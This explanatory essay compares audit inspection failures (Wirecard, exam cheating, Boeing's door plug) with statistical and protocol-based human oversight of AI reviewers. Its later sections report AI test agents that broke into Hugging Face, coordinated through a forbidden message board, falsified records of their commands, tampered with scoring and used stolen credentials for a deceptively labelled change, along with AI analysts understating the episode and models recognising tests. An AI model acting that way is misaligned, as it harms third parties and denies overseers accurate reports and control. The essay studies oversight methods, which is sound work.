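From 2016 to 2018, EY did not check directly with a Singapore bank that was supposed to hold large sums for Wirecard, according to a Financial Times report described in City A.M.'s *German regulator examines EY over Wirecard audits*. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and an outside trustee. An inspector could have seen from the file that the bank had not replied. But if Wirecard or the trustee had supplied a convincingly forged bank letter, the file would have looked complete,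 and the only way to discover the forgery would have been to ask the bank.

Inspectors who review audits can seldom check the company's own records. PCAOB inspectors, for example, have no direct access to a company's books, so a problem can stay hidden even when the audit looks good. Reviewing more audit files would not help them detect a convincing forgery. Reviewing the audit firm's procedures would not help either if the auditors had followed them and received a false answer.

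The German accounts regulators, FREP and BaFin, had a related difficulty. The law required them to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, and only prosecutors could carry out a full forensic investigation. Both regulators thought they needed strong grounds before notifying prosecutors, but ESMA doubted that they had the power to demand the information that would have supplied those grounds. BaFin went to the prosecutors on 18 June 2020, after EY had told it that confirmations for the €1.9 billion were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

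Checking directly with third parties is easier for auditors than for inspectors, because auditors already have access to the client. After Wirecard's collapse, Germany's institute of auditors explained how its members should obtain outside confirmations, especially where a trustee holds the money. In the United States, a standard for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025 requires auditors to confirm cash balances or otherwise get evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source. Inspectors can then check the file to see whether the auditor contacted the bank, but they still have to trust that the reply came from the bank.

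### Files that change before the inspector arrives

Sampling fails when a firm alters the audit file before inspection, even if inspectors select the right audit. KPMG improved its work papers after the leak, and this came to light only because one of its partners reported the leak.

Firms can alter files without a leaked inspection list, since a firm that knows which of its audits are bad can guess where inspectors might find trouble. In December 2016, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for issuing false audit reports and then altering work papers and misleading investigators to cover this up.

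Process review is more likely to catch falsified work papers than reading the audit is. Inspectors could check whether the firm's software locks each file at the deadline, who can unlock it, and whether the software records every change. They could then compare the stored copy with the one the firm gave them. The new 14-day deadline for closing files makes these checks more useful, because any later change needs an explanation. But the checks don't catch work papers that staff invent within the 14 days, and they work only if the firm's administrators can't rewrite the log. An outside custodian could keep a dated digital fingerprint of each file, which would show any later change without revealing the contents.

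### Cheating in the firms' own exams

Audit firms train their staff in accounting rules, independence and ethics, and then test them. Reviewers of a firm's quality-control system would want to see records showing that everyone took the courses and passed. At several large firms, those records looked good partly because staff had shared the test answers.

In June 2025, the PCAOB fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and the Dutch firm of EY $2.5 million (PCAOB, 2025). Between 2018 and 2022, hundreds of people at each firm, including partners, had shared test answers or received them without reporting it. Some of the tests covered professional integrity. All three settled without admitting or denying the findings.

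The misconduct extended to people responsible for preventing it. Deloitte's chief quality officer in the Netherlands resigned after it emerged that he had received the answers to a mandatory test shortly before taking it, according to Accountancy Age's *Big Four firms fined over exam cheating scandal* (2025). A PwC partner gave up a senior leadership post for taking a test alongside a colleague. Inspectors who review a firm's quality control rely heavily on interviews with people in posts like these. The certification that QC 1000 requires also gives little assurance if the people who sign it took part in the misconduct.

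A year earlier, KPMG's Dutch firm had received a larger fine, $25 million, because it had also misrepresented what it knew about five years of cheating (PCAOB, 2024). The chief executive learned that the firm had given investigators inaccurate information but told no one for months. The firm corrected the information only when a second whistleblower came forward, according to WTTL's *PCAOB Auditor Cheating Reflects Inappropriate Tone at the Top*. The PCAOB's announcement about the other three firms does not explain how their cheating was first discovered, but it does state that their controls remained inadequate after they learned of extensive answer sharing at another major firm.

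Exam cheating also occurred outside the Netherlands. EY paid the SEC $100 million in 2022 over cheating on ethics exams, and the PCAOB sanctioned nine firms for exam cheating between 2021 and April 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *US audit regulator imposes record penalty on KPMG Netherlands for exam cheating* (2024). The SEC's 2019 order against KPMG in the United States describes staff changing the exam server's settings to lower the pass mark.

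Reading audit files would not have exposed the cheating. The trade site Going Concern, in *The PCAOB Made a Triple Sweep of Big 4 Cheaters*, claims that many of the firms had inspections without a single deficiency while the cheating went on, and treats this as a reason to take it less seriously. That may be partly fair, since an experienced auditor can copy the answers to a dull test and still do a good audit. But inspectors usually review few audits at such firms. If they read seven, as they did at PwC's Canadian firm, and found no faults, a third of the firm's audits could still be faulty.

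Sampling would have worked if someone had sampled the tests. Suppose one in five staff had cheated, and half of those would fail a supervised resit. If 20 randomly chosen staff sat one, the chance that at least one cheat failed would be 88%. Some honest staff would fail too, so the firm would need to compare the resit results with the original ones. It could also look for people who finished an hour-long test in three minutes. Both checks are easy to run and, unlike a completion record, test whether staff know the material.

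### Faults that everyone shares

Answer sharing was widespread at the Dutch firms of all four of the largest networks. An inspector who compared the four firms' training records would have found nothing unusual about any of them, because comparison finds weak firms by how they differ from the others and so misses a fault that all of them have.

A fixed standard avoids this difficulty provided inspectors apply it differently from the people they inspect, but the two groups often come from the same profession. Ralf Bose, who ran APAS from 2016, had been a senior partner at KPMG. He later admitted to parliament that he had bought Wirecard shares in April 2020 and sold them at a loss the following month, while APAS was investigating Wirecard's audits, according to City A.M.'s *German audit watchdog head faces investigation over Wirecard share trading*. The trades were a conflict of interest,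 and they also suggest that he did not expect Wirecard to collapse within weeks, although he was unusually well placed to doubt that it would survive.

A better-documented example is how FREP and BaFin monitored the media. FREP missed signals in the international media, and BaFin relied on FREP's media review when deciding whether to ask for an examination, so only FREP was monitoring the media for this purpose. ESMA told BaFin to make its own assessment and told both authorities to read the international financial press.

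Overlap of this kind can cancel much of the benefit of a second tier. Suppose auditors miss 10% of serious errors, and the inspectors who read their files have an overall miss rate of 35%, the average in the AICPA's random samples. If the inspectors' misses are unrelated to the auditors', 3.5% of serious errors get past both, but if the inspectors miss every error the auditors miss, the full 10% do. In that second case, the inspectors' overall miss rate would be a poor guide to how many additional errors they catch.

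Sampling and process review both miss a shared fault if every reviewer believes the faulty practice is correct. A reviewer from another profession might ask a question that accountants no longer ask. Journalists and short sellers are also useful because they start from different information. The Financial Times spoke to people inside and around Wirecard, and APAS opened its preliminary inquiry into EY on 16 October 2019 because of the newspaper's reporting.

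### When the records are in order and the aircraft is not

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The aircraft had been in service for about two months.

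The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection of the refitted plug. They did not create the record, so when someone closed the plug without the bolts, no inspection followed.

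Here Boeing's own inspectors were the first tier, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the second. The FAA approves a manufacturer's production system and audits whether the manufacturer follows it. If FAA staff had sampled removal records at random and checked each for a completed inspection, they could not have found the record of this removal, because it did not exist. An auditor would say this test runs in the wrong direction for finding missing records. Checking the aircraft against the records can show whether recorded work was done properly, but to learn whether the records are complete, an auditor has to start from the aircraft, note which parts workers have opened and look for the paperwork.

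The safety board's final report, in 2025, attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give workers adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing parts. It also held the FAA partly responsible, because the agency's surveillance and audit planning had not ensured that Boeing addressed repeated faults in the same process. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general had similarly found that the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective, and made 16 recommendations. In June 2024, Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

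More direct inspection did find faults. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 audits of 737 MAX production that FAA staff carried out in the six weeks after the accident. The FAA was looking hard for problems by then and had not chosen the audits at random, so the 37% failure rate is not an estimate of how often Boeing's work was faulty in general. But it suggests that people who watched the work could find problems that earlier audits had not led Boeing to correct.

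Boeing delivered 396 of its 737s in 2023. If FAA inspectors had taken 20 of them apart at random, they would have had a 5% chance of choosing the aircraft with the missing bolts. The faulty practice behind the missing bolts was that workers sometimes opened parts without a record. If this was common, the inspectors would have had a much better chance of finding it in their sample. A process review that included time on the factory floor could have found it too.

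### Faults that reviewers find too late

In May 2024, the SEC closed BF Borgers, the audit firm discussed earlier. Its order found that at least three quarters of the filings from January 2021 to June 2023 that relied on the firm's audits and reviews did not meet PCAOB standards. Staff had copied work papers from earlier years, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that had never taken place.

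If three quarters of a firm's audits are bad, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The main difficulty would be recognising a bad audit, because a recycled work paper can look complete on its own. An inspector who compared it with the previous year's paper might notice the same wording, sample items and mistakes.

In 2023 BF Borgers was also one of eight US firms outside the large global networks that the PCAOB inspected every year. The PCAOB published its 2023 reports on the annually inspected firms in August 2024, six months faster than the year before but three months after the SEC had shut BF Borgers down. Investors who relied on these reports for a warning about the firm's most recent work would have received it after they had lost their auditor.

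Inspectors can refer suspicions to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC, so they may have helped to close BF Borgers. But an inspection finding does not stop a firm from signing opinions. The Part I.A rate for the whole group of eight firms was 53% in 2023 and 52% in 2024, after BF Borgers had left and another firm had joined. If a rate above 50% is normal for firms of this kind, a high rate at one of them does not show that it needs urgent action. The PCAOB would need other evidence to tell a fraudulent firm from an overstretched one.

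In Germany, authorities were also slow to share warnings with each other. According to a newspaper report quoted in the Bundesregierung's *Konzernabschlüsse der Wirecard AG*, EY told APAS, the audit inspectorate, on 13 February 2019 that it suspected irregularities at Wirecard. Two days later, BaFin, the financial regulator, asked FREP to examine the company's accounts for the first half of 2018. If the newspaper was right, both APAS and BaFin had reason to worry that week. BaFin did not tell APAS about the examinations it had requested until 20 May 2020, fifteen months later.

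BaFin explained that nobody had audited the half-year accounts, so APAS had no audit to look into. Secrecy rules also limited what APAS could tell BaFin. APAS could report signs that a company had broken accounting rules, but ESMA understood that APAS could not pass on a finding that the auditor had broken auditing rules. This gap is strange because a bad audit is a good reason to look again at the accounts. BaFin's own staff did not share everything with each other either. Its company accounts team did not know about some of the articles on Wirecard, even when the share price had fallen sharply after them.

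FREP was also slow. ESMA thought that FREP and BaFin should have extended the 2018 examination to Wirecard's business with outside payment processors well before October 2019, because newspapers had questioned since early 2019 whether the revenues from that business existed. BaFin could have taken over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. But as the second-tier overseer, it depended on FREP for the evidence it needed to judge that work, and FREP gave it too little information to form such doubts.

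### What more capacity would cure

Reviewing more audits would help most with bad audits that the sample misses. If APAS had reviewed a fifth of audits each year instead of a tenth, its chance of randomly selecting at least one of the three Wirecard audits would have risen from 27% to 49%. In August 2020, 15 of APAS's 67 posts were vacant, although the government considered its staffing basically sufficient. FREP's failure is harder to blame on a staff shortage, because ESMA judged that both FREP and BaFin had adequate resources and had put enough of them into Wirecard.

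The table gives the likely effect of doubling the number of reviews, without changing what the reviewers look at or what powers they have.

| Cause of the miss | Effect of twice as many reviews | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Bad audit outside the sample | Up to twice the chance of opening it | Selecting by possible damage and following up outside allegations |
| Decisive evidence outside the file | Little, if the file looks complete | Asking the bank or other third party directly |
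| Altered work papers | Little | A locked copy that the firm cannot change |
| Exam cheating | Almost none from reading more audits | Supervised resits for a random few |
| Fault that firms and inspectors share | None while inspectors consider it normal | Reviewers with different training and sources |
| Work missing from the records | None from reading more records | Starting from the product or watching the work |
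| Slow response to known faults | Possibly negative, if new findings join a queue | Deadlines, shared information and power to stop the work |

Some of these remedies also cost money, but an inspectorate could pay for several by dropping a few file reviews. Supervised resits for 20 people, for example, would take an afternoon. Others need a change in the law. The PCAOB cannot decide on its own to inspect a company's books, and APAS could not legally have told BaFin everything it knew about EY, however many inspectors it had.

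## Human sample checks on AI reviewers

Suppose an AI system answers 100,000 customer questions a month. An AI reviewer, the first-tier overseer, reads every answer and flags it as faulty or clears it. People, the second tier, then check a few hundred of its verdicts. Because they have the questions and answers, they can repeat the whole review of any item they pick, which PCAOB inspectors can't do with an audit. They can't do this for all 100,000, so they have to infer how reliable the other verdicts are from the few hundred they check.

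Audit inspection may move towards a similar arrangement if PCAOB staff pursue their idea of having AI do a first pass and people handle "follow-up and finalization". The AI would use self-training "normative" models to examine firms' quality control and the focus areas of individual audits. The staff's slides don't define "normative", but such a model would presumably learn what a normal audit looks like and flag departures from it. If so, it would tend to miss any fault that all firms share.

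### Combining AI verdicts with human ones

The easiest way to estimate how many of the 100,000 answers are faulty is to count the AI reviewer's flags, but then any bias in its verdicts goes straight into the estimate. Using only the human checks avoids this and wastes nearly all the AI reviewer's work. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use both. Their estimate of the fault rate is

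F + (H − A),

where F is the share of unchecked items that the AI reviewer flags, H is the share of checked items that people fault, and A is the share of those same checked items that the AI reviewer flags.

For example, suppose the AI reviewer flags 10% of the items and people check 200 at random. Among the 200, they find seven faults that it missed and three false alarms. The correction is (7 − 3)/200, or two percentage points, so they estimate that 12% of all items are faulty. The correction works even if nobody understands why the AI reviewer errs. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

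The variance of the estimate is

Var(a)/N + Var(h − a)/n,

where a is 1 if the AI reviewer flags an item and 0 if it clears it, h is the same for people, N is the number of items that only the AI reviewer examined, and n is the number that people checked. When N is large, the first term almost vanishes. The precision then depends on how often the two verdicts differ.

Suppose that 10% of items are faulty, that people check 200 items, and that the AI reviewer disagrees with them on 5% of items, half of them misses and half false alarms. Then h − a is 1 for 2.5% of items, −1 for another 2.5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 and the variance of the estimate is 0.05/200, or 0.00025. With n human checks alone, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9/n, so it would take 360 checks to match that precision. Using the AI reviewer's verdicts therefore improves the estimate as much as 160 extra human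 checks would, narrowing the 95% margin of error from 4.2 percentage points to 3.1.

That is a useful saving, but a small one for 100,000 AI reviews, and increasing them to a million would add almost nothing. The 5% disagreement rate also makes the AI reviewer look better than it is. Only 10% of items are faulty, and the reviewer misses faults in 2.5% of all items, so it misses one in four faulty items.

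An AI reviewer can make the estimate worse. Suppose the same reviewer is used on a system where only 1% of items are faulty. It misses faulty items at the same rate as before and still wrongly flags 2.8% of sound ones. Nearly four in five of its flags would then be false alarms. By the formula above, 200 human checks combined with its verdicts would be only as informative as 67 human checks alone.

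*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the AI verdicts get. Its estimate is H + λ(F − A), where setting λ to 1 gives the original method and setting it to 0 ignores the AI reviewer. The method uses the data to choose the best value in between, and the result is essentially never worse than using human checks alone. When 1% of items are faulty, 200 human checks combined with the AI verdicts give as precise an estimate as 236 human checks alone. In the example with a 10% fault rate, the best λ is about 0.72, and the 200 checks are equivalent to 418, compared with 360 under the original method.

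*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only make the estimate less precise, provided that whoever produced them did not use the data from the human checks. This condition would be easy to break in practice. If developers train the AI reviewer on the 200 human verdicts, it will agree with people more often on those 200 items than on the others, so the correction will be too small. They need fresh human checks after every such change.

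The method also treats human verdicts as the truth, so it estimates how many items people would fault if they checked them all. If people overlook a third of the faults, the estimate will be about a third too low. This is so even if the AI reviewer catches some of the faults that people overlook, because the formula counts those catches as false alarms.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the AI judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. The earlier correction for inspectors' mistakes, (q − f)/(1 − m − f), is a simple version of this idea. In the main example, the AI reviewer flags 10% of items (q), misses 25% of the faulty ones (m) and wrongly flags 2.8% of the sound ones (f), and the correction recovers the true fault rate of 10%. The newer method can also allow for a judge that is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others.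 Assumptions about a judge's error rates can make an estimate more precise, but wrong assumptions will bias it.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the saving often has to be small. They consider an AI system whose outputs are each right or wrong, an AI judge that can assess any number of outputs, and a limited number of true verdicts on randomly chosen outputs.

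1. Among unbiased estimators that use only these verdicts, none is more precise than the tuned estimator above. It makes each human check worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) checks, where ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the true ones.
2. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the system it judges, then ρ² is at most one half.

Under these conditions an AI judge can therefore at most double the value of each human check, however many outputs it examines.

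Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are faulty and the AI judge is wrong about 10% of all outputs. If the judge catches every fault, all its mistakes are false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. If it never raises a false alarm, all its mistakes are misses, so it misses every fault. With a judge that catches every fault, each human check gives as much information as 1.8 checks without the judge. With one that splits its mistakes evenly between false alarms and misses, the figure is 1.25.

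The main example slightly exceeds the limit, at about 2.1, because it breaks the second condition. Its AI reviewer judges 95% of items correctly, while only 90% of the items are sound. Dorner and colleagues give a higher limit of 2/ε for a judge that makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system it judges. The reviewer here makes half as many mistakes, so the limit is four.

Dorner and colleagues have in mind a weaker model judging a stronger one, since developers often use existing models to evaluate new ones. But when faults are rare, the condition that the judge is no more reliable than the system holds even for very good judges. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that is right 99.8% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as the system, so the limit of two applies.

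An AI reviewer's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to its value. Suppose one item in 40 is faulty and the reviewer flags one item in 40 at random. It will be right about 95% of the time and will flag the correct number of items on average, but its verdicts contain no information about which items are faulty. Dorner and colleagues prove that a worthless judge like this can have any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

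The agreement rate is also a poor guide when people use AI verdicts to compare two systems. With 95% agreement, the verdicts can be biased by up to five points in either direction, and the bias may differ between systems, so the ranking is certain to be correct only if the true scores differ by more than ten points. If the better system correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong, then on yes-or-no questions the judge marks those extra correct answers as errors. In one test, Llama 3 70B supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Although it answers 79% of the questions correctly, its key produced a badly distorted ranking of the ten leading models.

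Dorner and colleagues then measured the possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the factor, but not above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies rarely found that the same correction increased the effective number of human checks by more than 50%.

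These models are from 2024 or earlier. Today's judges are far more capable, but so are the systems they judge, and the theorem depends only on the judge's capability relative to the system's. The more promising ways around it are to find tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, to train a specialised judge, or to stop choosing the human checks uniformly at random.

### Flagged items and cleared items

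If people check only what the AI reviewer flags, they save effort and can measure its false alarms, but they learn nothing about the problems it misses. The PCAOB staff's system would have this limitation if "follow-up" means that inspectors look into the matters the AI raises.

In the main example, the AI reviewer flags 10,000 of 100,000 items, and 7,500 of the flagged items are faulty. People who check 200 flagged items will confirm about 150 faults. They would get the same result whether the 90,000 cleared items contained 2,500 faults (a 25% miss rate for the AI reviewer) or 22,500 (a 75% miss rate).

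Checking only flags can also make a worse reviewer look better. An AI reviewer that flags only the 1,000 most blatant faults might be right about 99% of its flags but miss about 90% of the faults. If developers train it on whether people confirm or reject its flags, they will reward it for flagging cautiously and never penalise it for missing a fault.

To measure how many faults an AI reviewer misses, people have to read items it has cleared. If they read 200 of these at random, they should find five or six faults, which is enough to show that the AI misses a substantial number but not to estimate the rate precisely. An inspectorate that used AI for the first pass could have its inspectors read some of the cleared audits without seeing the AI's conclusions.

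People can divide 200 checks between the items the AI flagged and the items it cleared, then weight the results by the size of each group. To estimate the overall fault rate in the main example, the best division is about 45 flagged items and 155 cleared ones. The cleared items get most of the checks because there are nine times as many of them, and each fault found there that the AI missed represents many others. Divided this way, the 200 checks are worth about 490 random human checks, compared with 418 when people choose all 200 without regard to the AI verdicts.

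The advantage is greater when faults are rarer. With a fault rate of 1%, 200 checks divided this way would be worth about 490 on paper, compared with 236 for a uniform random sample. This gain exceeds the factor-of-two limit, which applies only to uniform sampling. But 155 cleared items would contain only 0.4 missed faults on average, and most samples would contain none, so the calculation becomes trustworthy only with several thousand checks. When Dorner and colleagues combined the correction with separate sampling of different groups of questions, it rarely beat ordinary sampling of the same groups by more than a factor of two.

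No division of this kind helps much with very rare harm. If the AI reviewer has cleared a million items and ten of them are harmful, 1,000 random checks have about a 1% chance of finding at least one. People would have to check about 259,000 items to raise that chance to 95%.

The chance of finding a harmful item improves if people check the items most likely to be harmful. Suppose the AI reviewer also scores each cleared item for suspicion, and all ten harmful items are among the 10,000 most suspicious. Then 1,000 random checks within that group have a 65% chance of finding at least one. This depends on the AI reviewer having some doubt about the items it got wrong. If it clears a harmful item with complete confidence, the item will get a low suspicion score and people will be less likely to check it.

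### Letting an opponent choose what to check

Another way to find the right item to check is to give a second AI a reason to point it out. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each wins only if the other loses, so if one makes a false claim, its opponent should direct the judge to the weakest point.

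"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two AI players argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% with the same number of pixels. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The judge was no better, so the gain came from the choice of pixels.

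For a longer piece of work, the opponents can narrow the dispute in rounds. Suppose an AI claims that a calculation with a million steps is correct. It divides the calculation into ten parts and states the result of each. Its opponent picks the part it disputes, and the first AI divides that part into ten again. After six rounds, one step remains, and a person checks it. A person who checked one random step instead would have a one in a million chance of finding a single faulty step.

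In the idealised theory, which assumes that both sides play perfectly, this would let a judge who can check only calculations of reasonable length get the right answer to any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

Debate makes several assumptions that random sampling does not:

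- The opponent can find the fault.
- It gains by exposing the fault and does not collude with the AI it opposes.
- The work divides into parts that the two sides can argue about separately.
- The person judges the last remaining part correctly.

The ability to find the fault has caused the most theoretical trouble. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to defend a true answer. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by designing protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with exponentially more.

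A dishonest debater can also create an obfuscated arguments problem by breaking a false claim into many plausible parts without anyone, itself included, knowing which part is wrong. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes a debate in which one AI divides the claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The debate continues on estimates that the first AI disputes. The second AI can express doubt through its estimates, so it doesn't have to locate the flaw. The honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent only if the answer is stable, meaning that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. An argument whose conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 steps being exactly right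 may not be stable.

### Making a fault show up everywhere

Overseers can require the AI to present its work in a form that spreads any fault throughout, which makes the fault easier to find by sampling. Computer scientists achieved this for mathematical proofs in the early 1990s with probabilistically checkable proofs. They showed how to rewrite an ordinary proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any attempted proof of a false statement at least half the time. Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million.

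The spreading relies on a property of polynomials. Suppose two people each have a list of 1,000 numbers and want to know whether the lists are identical. If the lists differ in one place, comparing a random place reveals it 0.1% of the time. But each person can find the polynomial of degree 999 or less that passes through their 1,000 numbers and write out its value at a million points. They do the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. Two different polynomials of that degree can agree at no more than 999 points, so if the lists differ in even one number, at least 99.9% of the million values will differ, and a single random comparison will almost certainly reveal it.

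In a full probabilistically checkable proof, the checker must also test that the long table comes from a polynomial of low degree and that the steps of the original proof follow from one another. The AI must fix the whole table before it learns which places the checker will read, much as a firm should close its files before inspectors draw their sample.

The method works only if someone first states the claim in formal terms, with rules that settle whether each step is valid. That is possible for a claim that a program returns a sorted list, but not for a claim that a customer received good advice or that a bank has set aside enough for bad loans. The method also can't detect a false starting point, so an AI could use a forged bank letter to give a flawless proof that a company's cash adds up to €1.9 billion. And since the few bits that the checker reads mean nothing to a person, a computer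 would do the checking and people would have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they care about.

### Reviewing the review

People could also ask AI systems to critique one another's reviews and then judge only the last critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) starts from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing it. By the same logic, checking a critique should be easier than writing one. If this pattern continues, a person who can't judge an AI's answer might still be able to judge a critique of a critique of it.

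Wen and colleagues tested this idea in three settings and concluded that criticising a critique is easier than writing the original critique. In the first setting, people criticised other people's answers and critiques, up to critiques of critiques of critiques. In the second, people judged chains of critiques that an AI had written about its own outputs, on tasks where the AI did better than the average person. In the third, AI systems did all the work.

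A critique may be easier to judge than the original answer because it narrows the question. A person who can't tell whether a long legal analysis is right may be able to tell whether a reviewer has quoted a clause correctly. But the first reviewer chose that clause, and if the error is elsewhere, later reviewers may judge the critique correctly and still miss the error. Humans would still need to check a random sample of the original answers to find out how often this happens.

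*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies overseers that are weaker than the systems they oversee. It treats oversight as a game between the two and rates both players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games. In each game, a player's strength rises with its general ability, but only within a certain range. Below that range the player is too weak to play the game at all, and above it further ability makes no difference.

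The study then considers nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chances of success were:

| Game | Chance that nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden traitors) | 13.5% |
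| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for even stronger systems. Even in debate, the most favourable game, oversight fails nearly half the time. These figures are calculated from a model that Engels fitted to games between AI systems, so they depend on how well such games represent real oversight.

Adding levels of oversight doesn't always help, because every level has to succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger with a single level then succeeds half the time. With two levels that each cover 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With four levels of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Two levels are therefore better than one or four. If the rules gave the overseer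 no advantage, each added level would make oversight less likely to succeed. Engels derives the best number of levels for different conditions.

### Reviewing 70,000 messages in six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated through a message board that they were not supposed to have. OpenAI let two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about how the investigators reviewed more material than they could read in full.

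The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of what individual agents did and reasoned. To read every transcript, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 a day and do nothing else. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". These agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI supplied free.

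Most of the AI analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, estimates in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the same model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators had no access to the main model involved.

For many questions, the investigators ran an AI classifier over every transcript. They used one sweep to look for agents that had falsified the record of their actions by making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. It found 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators also found several cases that the sweep had missed, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

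The investigators' wording of a question could affect the result more than any error in applying it. A sweep with narrow criteria found that at least 20% of agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier sweeps found about 50%, but their looser criteria also counted some other kinds of tampering with the scoring. In another analysis, the investigators merged two categories of message because the classifier could not reliably tell them apart.

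They also drew 30 agents at random to estimate how far one leading agent's influence had spread. Nine of the 30 (30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 49%) had at some point received assignments that originated with that agent. The estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the agent's influence was widespread.

The AI analysts also made mistakes of judgement. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, giving it a harmless-sounding description. The AI that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the episode, it suggested that the first may have overstated how worrying it was. The investigators did not see either AI plainly lie, but both understated how serious the episode was, and a reader who relied on the second review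 would have been misled further.

The investigation also depended on the selection of material, because OpenAI set the period it covered and supplied the data. The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI and worked with a smaller set of transcripts. In their drafts, they described the gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They then checked that the new data contained the vast majority of the agents' communication, and revised their report substantially. They could not repeat some of the earlier analyses on the full set, so a few findings still rest on the smaller one.

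Human checks of cleared transcripts could have turned the count of 96 into an estimate of the total. Suppose people had read a random 60 of the roughly 1,200 transcripts in which the sweep found no falsification, and had found it in three. The best estimate would then be about 60 missed cases, and the total could be anywhere from about 110 to 260. Even this would count only falsification that a person can see in a transcript. The cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, and METR could not rule out more sophisticated ones, which would have been designed to be harder to detect.

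## Where the audit parallel holds for AI oversight and where it fails

Inspectors can generalise from the audits they review only if those audits resemble the rest. KPMG broke this condition when it improved the files on a leaked list of audits due for inspection. An AI system could break it without a leak if it recognised tests and behaved better in them than in real use. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

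### Whether models can recognise a test

To measure this ability, researchers show a model records of earlier tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and ask it which are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that Needham and colleagues built in 2025 from 1,000 such records and tried on nine leading models. Given one record of each kind, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For records from agents, which use tools over many steps, it would do so about 95% of the time. These figures are approximate because *EvalDetectBench* found that results depend on which questions researchers ask each model and which model produced the records.

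A model can also carry this information without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from real ones using only a model's internal activity. The classifier scored above 70% on the same measure in all six models examined.

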